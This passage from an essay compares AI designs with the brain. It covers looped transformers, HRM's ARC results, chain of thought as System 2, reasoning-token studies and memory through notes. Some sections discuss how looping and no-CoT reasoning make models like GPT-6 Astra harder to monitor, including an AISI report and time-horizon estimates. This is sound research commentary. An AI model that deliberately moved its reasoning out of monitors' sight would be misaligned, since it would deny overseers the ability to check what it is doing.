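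During training, the transformer's first proposal gradually approached the final state. After training, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could remove the loop with little loss of performance. For these models, recurrence was most useful for training a feedforward network.

Looping can sometimes replace written reasoning entirely. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) got a looped model with 3 billion weights to score within a point of written chain-of-thought reasoning on school mathematics, while reasoning 2.5 to 6.9 times faster. But they trained the loops on the correct written steps, which someone had to supply first.

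### A model that copied the brain more closely

All these designs borrow very little from neuroscience beyond the idea of recurrence. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), published in June 2025 by Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient, borrows more. Its design was inspired by the way different parts of the brain work at different speeds. A slow module plans and a fast one works out details. They take turns updating a shared state, and an outer loop feeds the model's draft answer back in for another attempt until a learned signal stops it.

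HRM has only 27 million weights but reportedly scored 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. Posts about it on X drew more than four million views.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, then ran the model itself. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports a score of 32 percent on tasks that aren't available online. ARC Prize considers this impressive for such a small model and thinks the drop is at the high end of normal variation. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2 percent.

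ARC Prize changed one part of HRM at a time to find out where its performance came from. It replaced the two brain-inspired modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM, and with a single outer round the two scored the same. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

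The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing one round of refinement in training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from refinement during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one, even when it was allowed only one round in the test. This agrees with Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's findings in a quite different system.

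ARC Prize also trained HRM on only the 400 tasks used for scoring, giving it their worked examples but not their test questions. The score fell only from 41 to 31 percent, so most of the ability came from studying those particular puzzles. HRM identifies each puzzle by a code that it learned in training, so it can't start on an unfamiliar puzzle the way a person who is good at them can.

Huang and colleagues later added the fast and slow states to a language model while keeping computation equal. Scores changed by more than a point on six of ten tests, rising on three and falling on three. Competition mathematics fell from 29.2 to 22.0 percent. Their version used the same layers for both states, so separate fast and slow modules might still do better.

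The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) tested both a vague lesson from the brain and a specific one. Letting the network revise its own output, the vague lesson, helped. But the Universal Transformer had already used a similar loop in 2018, so finding it required no new study of the brain. The specific lesson, about fast and slow modules, made little difference.

### What OpenAI has said about Astra

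On 1 September 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra came out, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, in The Information, reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the report relied on an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development", who said the technique was recurrent depth, also called looping.

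Pachocki replied on X, and TNW (2026) quotes him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He gave one number, saying the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, goes further, writing that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised more details later.

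OpenAI's longer publications in September 2026 did not confirm that GPT-6 Astra uses looping. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning but not the network's design. Pachocki's essay of 6 September doesn't mention looping. On 9 September, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

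Astra probably uses loops, because a company that hadn't used them would have had good reason to say so while safety researchers were accusing it of recklessness. But the factor of two suggests that it repeats layers only a few times. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's number of layers, but if it was 100, the limit would be 200. A 100-layer Astra could then run its middle 50 layers at most three times, whereas Huginn ran its looped layers 32 times on average.

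Nobody outside OpenAI has compared Astra with an unlooped version, so outside researchers don't know how much looping contributes to its abilities. Astra set a record on ARC-AGI-3, where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 percent. But a large part of Astra's score came from software that preserved its reasoning between requests, which is unrelated to running layers again. Pachocki attributes progress in AI mainly to computing power and sees new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling".

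The system card also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Looping could cause that, but Pachocki gives other reasons, including that better pretraining makes models smarter even when they don't write out their thoughts. Many safety researchers worry more about what comes next than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

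### A looped model anyone can inspect

There is no such doubt about Inkling 2 Mini, because its weights are public. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the model on 20 November 2026. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) explains that the model runs its middle layers three times for every token.

The model stores 26.4 billion weights and uses 3.4 billion of them for any one token. Because of the loops, it performs as many weight operations as if it used 5.4 billion. If $x$ is the number of active weights in the looped layers, the two extra passes account for the difference:

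$$3.4 + 2x = 5.4$$

So about 1 billion of the 3.4 billion active weights are in the loop. The whole model takes up about 20 gigabytes, and the company's researchers ran it on a laptop. On one coding test for AI agents, it solved 48.2 percent of the tasks, more than any other open model with under 100 billion weights.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping, because the other models were trained differently. The company therefore also released a research model whose number of loops can vary. When the model wasn't allowed to write out its reasoning, it could do tasks that take a person 16 seconds with one pass, and tasks that take a person 37 seconds with three. On a test of serial reasoning, it kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it had trained with, so exceeding the number of loops used in training need not make a model unstable right away. When it could write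 out its reasoning, the reasoning got shorter with more loops but stayed readable.

More passes also made long texts easier for the models. Factual knowledge didn't improve, which agrees with Huang's trivia scores even though a different laboratory trained these models.

### Were the neuroscientists right?

Transformers learned to program and prove theorems even though information moves only upward through their layers, so any prediction that AI couldn't get far without recurrence inside the network was wrong. Chain of thought does make the whole system recurrent, since the model's output comes back as input, and it shows that serial computation matters. But models can get that benefit from text, without anything like the feedback connections of the cortex.

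Engineers now have their own reasons to use loops. Huang and colleagues point out that chips' computing speed is growing much faster than their memory, which makes reusing the same weights attractive. Kahn mentions that companies complain about the cost of the best models, and adds that hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy.

Kahn writes that studies have found looped models matching standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computation, though the saving depends heavily on which models are compared. Huang's large looped model had 75 percent fewer weights than its unlooped counterpart but used just as much computation. Looping can still reduce total computation if it lets a smaller model do the job or if the model needs to write fewer tokens.

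The small number of loops in recent models is also evidence against the idea that recurrence was the key missing ingredient. Huginn averaged 32 loops in 2025, while Ouro used four. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, a 2026 model trained on 28 trillion tokens, which runs its 22 layers twice. Inkling 2 Mini uses three passes. As looped models moved from experiments into products, developers settled on a few loops, as one would expect if looping improves efficiency but extra loops soon add little.

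The neuroscientists' argument that recurrence saves hardware has held up better. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte said that recurrence compresses a long computation into limited hardware, and Huang and colleagues give a similar reason for looping a language model. A skull and a laptop both limit how much a system can store, and reusing the same parts helps in both cases. Similar constraints led to a similar design, as with the wings of birds and aeroplanes. This gives no particular reason to expect AI to adopt the cortex's other features.

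### Looping over depth and feedback over time

The resemblance between looped transformers and the brain's feedback loops is fairly loose. In a looped transformer, the last layer of the middle group passes its result back to the first layer of that group, so the model does have feedback in the sense that later processing can influence earlier layers. But this feedback never reaches the layers before the loop, whereas feedback in the visual system reaches the primary visual cortex, where the analysis of the image begins. Feedback in the cortex also travels through its own connections, which a standard loop lacks.

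Looped transformers also differ from the cortex in timing. A looped transformer repeats its computation on the same text for a fixed number of rounds, outputs a token, then starts on the next one. Unlike older recurrent networks, it doesn't carry a single evolving state through the whole text. The cortex continuously receives new sights and sounds while it is still processing earlier ones, and its current activity affects how it processes the new ones.

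Some language models use state-space layers, which carry a state from token to token and are closer to recurrence over time. Developers adopted them mainly because they process long texts with less computation. To keep training fast, most of these layers update the state with a simple linear rule that a chip can calculate for many tokens in parallel. This loses much of the serial depth that made recurrence interesting.

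Of the features of cortical recurrence, engineers have made the least use of its flexible duration. Kar's monkeys took a little longer over hard pictures, and people can spend minutes on a hard problem. Inkling 2 Mini gives every token three passes, however obvious or important the next word is. HRM could vary its number of rounds, but ARC Prize found that this changed its score by only a few points compared with always running 16. For now, language models mostly get more time on difficult problems by writing more.

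## Serial reasoning: is chain of thought like human deliberation?

Many people describe a language model's chain of thought as its System 2. The comparison is older than reasoning models. In December 2019 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, gave a NeurIPS talk called "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning". He placed what neural networks could already do, such as recognising images, under System 1, and planning, logic and step-by-step reasoning under System 2. He thought deep learning would have to be extended to cover System 2.

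Bengio took some of his ideas for this from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, conscious thought holds only a few items at once and makes them available to the rest of the brain. He wanted networks with a similar bottleneck, in which modules exchange only a little information at a time. He didn't want to go back to the handwritten rules of older AI.

Others had made the same comparison. In 2017, Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber described a game-playing program in which a network quickly suggests moves and a slower search looks ahead. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2023 lecture that LLMs had only a System 1, and that people would like to be able to give an LLM half an hour to think.

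OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on average, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12 percent. It also did better the longer it reasoned, which is what Karpathy had asked for.

### Rewarding whole attempts

DeepSeek's published method for R1 shows how a model comes to reason at length. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

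$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

The algorithm makes every token in attempt $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about +1.7 for the correct attempts and −0.6 for the wrong ones.

If attempts that include a check succeed more often, training makes checking more common, even though nobody labels the useful steps or specifies how long the reasoning should be. The average length of R1-Zero's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training.

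The people who expected slow serial thinking to matter were right, though they were less right about how it would be implemented. A reasoning model has no workspace or separate planning module, and the same layers produce both quick answers and long deliberation.

### People's seconds and models' tokens

Andrea de Varda, a researcher in Evelina Fedorenko's lab at MIT, and four colleagues tested whether people and reasoning models have more in common than taking longer on hard problems. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, November 2025), they compared how long people spent on a problem with how many tokens a reasoning model wrote about it. They counted tokens rather than seconds because a model's speed depends on the computer it runs on.

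There were seven tasks, one of them ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. A later study, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, reused the other six and gives these details:

| Task | Problems | People tested | People's accuracy | R1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 84 | 60 | 96% | 100% |
| Sums in words | 84 | the same 60 | 95% | 94% |
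| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 | 85% | 100% |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 | 84% | 100% |
| Relational reasoning (if A is above B and B is above C...) | 84 | 310 | 72% | 94% |
| Intuitive judgements about causes | 144 | 58 | 82% | 89% |

De Varda's team tested whether, within each task, R1 wrote more about the problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that this correlation averaged 0.57. Across tasks, the correlation between average human time and average number of tokens was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and R1 the fewest tokens, while the coloured grids took the most of both. Five other open models gave similar results.

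The 0.57 correlation is more informative than the 0.97. Its square, about a third, is the share of the variation in human times that R1's token counts account for within a typical task. The 0.97 rests on only seven points, with a rough 95 percent interval from 0.80 to almost 1, and almost any sensible measure of work would also rank two-digit sums below grid puzzles.

Still, nobody had trained R1 to take longer on the same problems as people. Fedorenko told MIT News, in *The cost of thinking*, that until recently she had been among those who thought neural networks that could reason were a long way off.

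### Do the tokens measure effort or just verbosity?

PNAS published three critical letters, each with a reply from de Varda's team. Ivan Vankov and colleagues argued that the length of a model's reasoning text may be a habit. They found that changing the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, barely affected its accuracy on five of six tasks. They also noted that models write at length about questions like "2 + 2 = ?".

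De Varda's team replied that the length of a chain of thought is linked to accuracy and increases with the features that make a problem complex. On this view, "2 + 2" is at the lowest end of the range of complexity.

Vankov is right that reasoning models waste tokens. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes them writing tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, for very little gain. Some keep reasoning even when told to answer directly. But adding a constant excess to every token count doesn't change the correlation between token count and difficulty, so a model can waste many tokens and still use more of them on harder problems.

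Hu and Wang tested the effort setting more thoroughly, using two sizes of GPT-OSS, three settings and the six tasks in the table. The match with human times barely changed, and the correlation across tasks was 0.89 at every setting. They conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort between problems, and that the setting only limits the total.

However, the setting barely changed how much the models wrote, and it had no effect on arithmetic. Hu and Wang say that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the lengths didn't change. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, so this part of the study is weak evidence for either side.

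Their arithmetic results are better evidence. They compared easy and hard sums in four ways, such as adding two numbers versus three. The models wrote more about the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Sums with three numbers take more text to copy out, so that comparison could reflect the length of the question. Carrying is a fairer test, since 17 + 25 is no longer than 12 + 25. People were reliably slower when they had to carry in sums written in digits, but not in sums written in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern, but the smaller model didn't. A mere habit of writing at length would not easily explain that pattern.

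### Does the text show how the model thinks?

In the second letter, Yueqing Hu, who later ran the effort study with Wang, raised a different worry, that a model's chain of thought may help it reach an answer without describing how it got there. De Varda's team replied that the length of the text can measure how much thinking a problem takes even if the text doesn't describe that thinking accurately. People's accounts of their own thoughts aren't fully reliable either.

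I find the reply convincing about length, though accepting it means giving up the idea that readers can watch a model deliberate. De Varda seems to accept this. He told MIT News that the reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably isn't in language. That would fit the evidence from brain-damaged patients who reason well without words.

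Hu then looked at what happens when a model learns only the text. DeepSeek had trained six smaller models to imitate R1's written reasoning. Hu, Peng and colleagues compared them with R1 and with the models they started from:

| Models | Average correlation with human times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model asked to think step by step | 0.56 |
| The six smaller models before imitation | 0.53 |
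| The same six after imitation | 0.34 |

The imitators became less like people, although their average accuracy rose from 86 to 90 percent. Models can evidently get better at these problems without spending effort where people do.

Hu and colleagues say the imitators inflate their output by a constant factor of about 2.44, whatever the difficulty. But this can't explain the fall. The correlation uses the logarithm of the token count $C$, and

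$$\log(2.44\,C) = \log C + \log 2.44$$

so multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same amount to every problem and leaves the correlation exactly where it was. The imitators must also have changed which problems they wrote most about.

R1's training reinforced the habits that worked in its own attempts, while the imitators copied habits that suited a much larger model. This is a more likely explanation of the difference than the paper's other one, that imitation gives filler and crucial steps equal weight, because R1's own training also gives every token in an attempt the same credit, as the formula for $A_i$ shows.

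The paper concludes that human-like effort emerges from reinforcement learning. I doubt that, because DeepSeek-V3 scores 0.56 without R1's training, which suggests that most of the resemblance was already there.

### Birds and cars

In the third letter, Marin Dujmović compared people and reasoning models to a bird and a car. Both take longer to make a longer journey, but that doesn't mean they move in the same way. De Varda's team replied that they had claimed a similarity in the effort that problems require, which still needs explaining, and not a shared algorithm. In Marr's terms, the similarity concerns the problem to be solved more than the method.

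This settles most of the dispute, in Dujmović's favour as far as forecasting is concerned. Anything that solves problems step by step will write more when a problem needs more steps. A simple program that prints its working for long addition would also write more when it has to carry.

Comparing attempts at the same problem also shows a difference between people and models that the correlations don't capture. On the coloured-grid puzzles, people who solved a given puzzle had spent longer on it than people who failed, but the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. The reversal was less clear on relational problems. People seem to give up when they stop making progress, whereas models may keep writing.

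### Guessing explanations and judging invented words

Most of de Varda's tasks have a formal structure, so a model might learn which kinds of problem look hard and write more when it sees them. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to rule this out with abduction, choosing the best explanation for some facts. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The question is whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance, and its form doesn't show how hard it is.

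The study had 120 people and 160 such items. Longer items take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length from both measures. The remaining correlations for seven reasoning models ran from 0.23 to 0.55. Models and people also tended to fail on the same items. People were right 83 percent of the time on items R1 got right, and 48 percent of the time on items it got wrong.

DeepSeek-V3 was again close to R1, at 0.20 against 0.33, and the difference wasn't significant. The resemblance extends to everyday guesswork, but this study doesn't show that it depends on training a model to reason.

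The link between reasoning tokens and human response times doesn't extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used invented Italian words such as "troganerio" and asked which of two options was closer in meaning to each one. Only one of its eight comparisons between reasoning tokens and response times was significant (0.28, for OpenAI's o4-mini), and R1 showed no significant relationship. Even if there were no relationship, at least one of eight comparisons would be significant about a third of the time.

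Each experiment had only 50 items, too few to detect a correlation of 0.3 much more than half the time. The task also asked people for their intuition. Someone who hesitates between two nonsense words probably isn't working through steps, so a theory about System 2 gives no particular reason to expect a match here.

### Does thinking longer remove biases?

In psychology, System 2 is supposed to catch System 1's mistakes, not just take more time. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this directly on seven models, including four reasoning models. The test used 30 management decisions covering six biases, each in two versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail. An anchoring item, for example, mentions a number that should not affect the estimate.

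The reasoning models were slightly more biased than similar models that answered directly, though the difference could easily be chance. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias. Anchoring was the only bias that went in the human direction. Telling the model to restate the numbers in the question before answering reduced the anchoring effect on all five items ($p = 0.057$).

This fits the analogy poorly, but the models reasoned only briefly. GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens regardless of the allowance Kraishan requested, the Claude model averaged at most 620, and R1 used around 1,600. Models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens might do better. People who think harder don't always avoid anchoring either, so the textbook version of System 2 may be too high a standard for both people and models.

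### Learning games in a scanner

A chain of thought about one problem is a narrow sample of human thinking. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to ordinary learning. Thirty-two people played simple video games in an fMRI scanner without being told the rules. The objects were coloured squares, so players had to learn by trial and error which were keys, doors or enemies. Eight reasoning models from DeepSeek and Alibaba played the same games from a text description, with their earlier reasoning kept in the context window.

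The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. On a logarithmic scale, the gap from the human distribution of step counts was 0.28 for the most human-like model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and over 3 for two systems that learned each game from scratch by reinforcement learning.

In one closely examined run, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote long passages at the start of each attempt and when something new happened, and much shorter ones once play became routine. This looks a lot like how a person learns a skill.

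On other measures, the models looked less human. People solved 75 percent of the levels, while the models solved 11 to 65 percent. After a first win, people typically needed 32 steps to win the same level again, but the models needed 45 to 88. Some of the smaller models repeated their whole winning route, including detours, even after writing down a shorter route.

The models' internal activity also predicted brain activity roughly ten times as well as the reinforcement learning systems did. Correlations reached 0.07 to 0.10 in visual areas, which is low but normal for this kind of recording. This does not by itself show that the models reason like the players' brains.

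The experiment's evidence about deliberation comes from the behaviour rather than the brain scans. To compare a model with the scans, Botos and colleagues fed it each moment of a person's game and recorded its activity before it had written a single token. They left out all reasoning, and cutting the history of the game to a tenth made hardly any difference. They say the match reflects how the model represents the current state of the game, not how it plans or learns.

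A second gameplay study, *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026), tried to separate reasoning from action by changing the prompt. Prompts improved the match with the brain more in frontal, parietal and motor-planning areas than in early visual ones. But for models that handle images and text, the unique shares contributed by reasoning prompts (9.5 percent) and action prompts (12.4 percent) were similar. Nobody has yet recorded brain activity and a model's chain of thought on the same problem and shown that the steps correspond.

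### Hard problems without written steps

If chain of thought is a model's System 2, a model that can't write out its reasoning should be limited to quick judgements. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to expect this: in a transformer, any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the written text.

By late 2026, "sufficiently long" had become much longer than most people expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed problems that take the students about 6 minutes.

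*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* covers a wider range of tasks. ("No-CoT" means without chain of thought.) The researchers ran Astra on 37 sets of problems, 31 of which needed an answer of just one token, and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. They then estimated Astra's time horizon $h$ for a 50 percent success rate. The curve they fitted amounts to

$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

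where $k$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The fit gave 2.5 hours as the length of task that Astra completes half the time, but the researchers don't believe it. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the sets, and $k$ was only 0.28. With a curve that flat, Astra would succeed on 80 percent of tasks that take humans one minute and 50 percent of those that take 2.5 hours, so human time would be a poor predictor of which tasks Astra fails.

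So they added ten imaginary sets of problems lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets it had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes instead. Their overall judgement is 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour. A commenter objects that nobody knows Astra would score zero on two-hour tasks, and would say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes, which seems the safest reading.

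The individual scores say more than the average:

| Problems, answered without written steps | Astra's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Following ten links in a chain of facts | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles | 55% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku | 15% |

Astra is weak at sudoku and KenKen, which people usually solve by trying a number, following the consequences and going back if it fails. One would expect this kind of work to need more steps than a fixed number of layers allows, but a ten-link chain of facts can easily fit within those layers.

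Scores on competition mathematics rose by 12 points when the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of the question. Those numbers contain no information about the problem. A transformer processes its whole input at once, layer by layer, so the added numbers give it more positions in which to work in parallel but no more serial steps.

### Expertise, or something people don't have?

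The analogy could still hold if System 1 has absorbed part of System 2, as happens in people. A child adds 6 and 7 by counting on her fingers, and a few years later she just knows it's 13. A chess grandmaster sees a good move where a beginner has to calculate.

AI systems can sometimes learn to give immediately the answers they first reached by a slower process. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the moves that its own slow search would choose. The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with the search. The network alone rated 3,055, close to the earlier version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion. In 2024, Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta similarly trained an LLM to give immediately the answers it had previously reached by longer procedures. This worked for several tasks, but not for school mathematics.

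Astra's ability could have a similar origin, since reasoning models get an enormous amount of practice. But calling it expertise in the human sense raises two problems.

The first is the number of steps. By Feldman's count of 200 a second, a person who thinks for 15 minutes has time for 180,000 serial steps. If Astra's depth, including any looped layers, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, it has at most a few hundred for a one-token answer. It must therefore be recognising a shortcut or doing much of the work in parallel, rather than running through the person's steps quickly. Experts take shortcuts too, but only on the kinds of problem they have practised, so a mathematician can't solve an unfamiliar 40-minute problem at a glance.

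The second is where the ability comes from. If it comes mainly from the better pretraining that Pachocki mentions, Astra never solved these problems slowly before it solved them fast. It would instead have a much more powerful System 1 than any person has, built partly from people's written reasoning.

Researchers should be able to tell these apart by inventing a new type of puzzle and testing a model on it without written steps, before and after letting it practise with written steps. If the model succeeds only after practice, and only on that type of puzzle, "expertise" is a fair description. If each new generation of models does better before any practice, the analogy with human deliberation is no longer useful, and the Astral Codex Ten commenter who thought System 2 might just be System 1 used differently looks more right about machines than about people.

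Either result would weaken Herd's hope that LLM agents will stay easy to supervise because they think in English. Written reasoning would still be needed, though, since Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

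## Memory and learning after training: the sharpest disagreement

Byrnes and his opponents disagree most sharply about how far a system can get by keeping its earlier reasoning without changing its weights. GPT-6 Astra benefited from doing this. After 20 years in a career, a person thinks differently about it because her synapses have changed, while an LLM in the same job would have to rely on its notes.

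### Why brains have two memories

Herd's account of a fast hippocampus and a slow cortex matches the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published in 1995. In one of their examples, they took a small neural network already trained on facts about plants and animals, such as that robins fly and salmon swim, and taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly. When they trained the network on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to make mistakes about other animals, because the same weights stored all the facts. When they mixed the penguin in with the old examples, it learned more slowly but retained the earlier facts.

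A birdwatcher who sees her first penguin doesn't see every other bird again that afternoon. According to the theory, her hippocampus supplies the mixture of new and old by replaying the memory of the penguin to the cortex along with older memories, often during sleep. The hippocampus can record the penguin at once because it uses a small set of neurons that overlaps little with the sets for other memories.

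Experiments on rats support much of this. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton found that hippocampal cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues used electrical pulses to cut short the bursts of activity in which much of the replay happens. Rats treated this way learned a maze more slowly than rats given the same pulses slightly later.

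But the cortex can also learn fast. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues spent weeks teaching rats which flavours of food they could find at which places in an arena. The rats then learned two new pairs in a single trial, and still remembered them after the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later. It seems that new facts can reach the cortex fast if they fit an existing framework, but that building the framework takes time. Byrnes's argument about LLMs is about the frameworks rather than new facts that fit them.

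### Attention as a fast memory

The part of a transformer that most resembles the hippocampus mathematically is attention. For each token it has read, a model stores a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ in every layer. A new token with query $q$ gets back a mixture of the values:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i \frac{e^{\beta\, q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, q\cdot k_j}}\; v_i$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed scaling factor. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues pointed out that one kind of Hopfield network retrieves its memories by the same formula. Hopfield networks, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982, are associative memories: part of a stored pattern is enough to bring back the whole, as a few notes can bring back a song. In these networks the keys and the values are the same patterns. If a cue has a scaled match of 4 with one memory and 1 with another, the better match gets a share of

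$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{1}} \approx 0.95$$

so the network returns something close to a clean copy of that memory.

Imanol Schlag and colleagues made the link to synapses more direct in 2021. Without the exponentials and the sum that normalises them, attention becomes

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\,q = W q$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of weights, and every new token adds its own $v k^{\top}$ to it. This strengthens connections between units that are active together, which is roughly the rule Donald Hebb proposed for synapses in 1949. A model with this simplified attention does learn as it reads, but in temporary weights that disappear when the conversation ends.

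In 2022 James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Tim Behrens trained a modified transformer to predict its next sensory input as it moved around simulated environments. Some of its units came to behave like place cells and grid cells, the neurons that the hippocampus and a neighbouring area use to track location. The researchers also showed that the transformer was mathematically close to an existing model of the hippocampus.

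The result doesn't easily apply to chatbots. Whittington's network calculated its position from its own movements, whereas an LLM only needs each token's position in the text. More importantly, the comparison covers storing and retrieving memories but leaves out their slow transfer to the cortex, which is the part that LLMs in ordinary use don't have.

### Fifty days of notes

Some people think LLMs can do without that transfer. The author of *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects long context windows and good notes to be enough for most practical purposes, and gives some rough numbers. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the task in hand. It does ten tasks a day, and after each one it adds 1,000 tokens of reminders that stay in the window permanently, such as that the company prefers German. The window is then full after

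$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50\ \text{days}$$

Longer documents go on a disk, where the model can look them up. The author expects that by day 50 the developer will have released a better model, which inherits the reminders and compresses them. People have to store things in their synapses because their working memory holds only about ten items. On this view, a worker whose working memory never filled up might not need to.

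The author thinks notes don't work very well yet because they are hard to write: the model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack. Developers could train this skill by giving the notes to a fresh copy, setting it related and unrelated tasks, and rewarding good results and short notes. This proposal is untested, but coding agents already get some of the benefit. The policy writer Dean Ball reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would search his old projects, find that a dataset had caused trouble two months earlier, and plan around the problem.

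Byrnes replies that notes supply information, but a learner also needs the knowledge to understand it. He imagines giving Grog, a man from 30,000 BC, a database of 1,000 textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Grog looks up a rule about eye safety but doesn't know what a laser is, and he would need years of study before the database was any use. Someone objected that LLMs do know what lasers are, but Byrnes's point is about what nobody knows yet. A person who woke up in 2100 with textbooks on sciences that don't exist today would be as lost as Grog, and Byrnes thinks an LLM would be too.

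Dwarkesh Patel gives a more everyday example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that it would make no sense to build a training pipeline for every small judgement in every laboratory, each with its own way of preparing slides, when a human assistant just picks up such skills. Notes are probably least useful for skills like this, because even an expert can't easily write down what she sees.

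### Can a frozen network imitate a learner?

In March 2026 Byrnes argued that imitation can't teach a network with fixed weights to do what a learner does by changing its weights. His example is the deep Q network, a 2013 DeepMind program that learned Atari games by trial and error. Suppose a transformer learns to predict each move this program makes in Breakout, from its first random moves through a million rounds of improvement. If the transformer's weights are then frozen and it plays the game itself, Byrnes accepts that it may play well, but he doesn't expect it to keep improving beyond what it saw in training, as the original program could.

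To improve in the same way, the frozen transformer would have to work out, using only its temporary activity, what millions of weight changes would have done to a different network. The only way to get that result is to perform the millions of learning steps. An ideal predictor that could consider every possible program would find the deep Q network's learning rule and run it. But training a transformer finds only the best prediction a transformer can make, and Byrnes thinks no realistic transformer has a second large learning algorithm running inside it.

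He also gives a human example, Joe. He thinks an LLM can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics), because its training text includes writing by people who have already learned it. But he thinks the LLM can't imitate the month of learning itself, at least not in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has written about.

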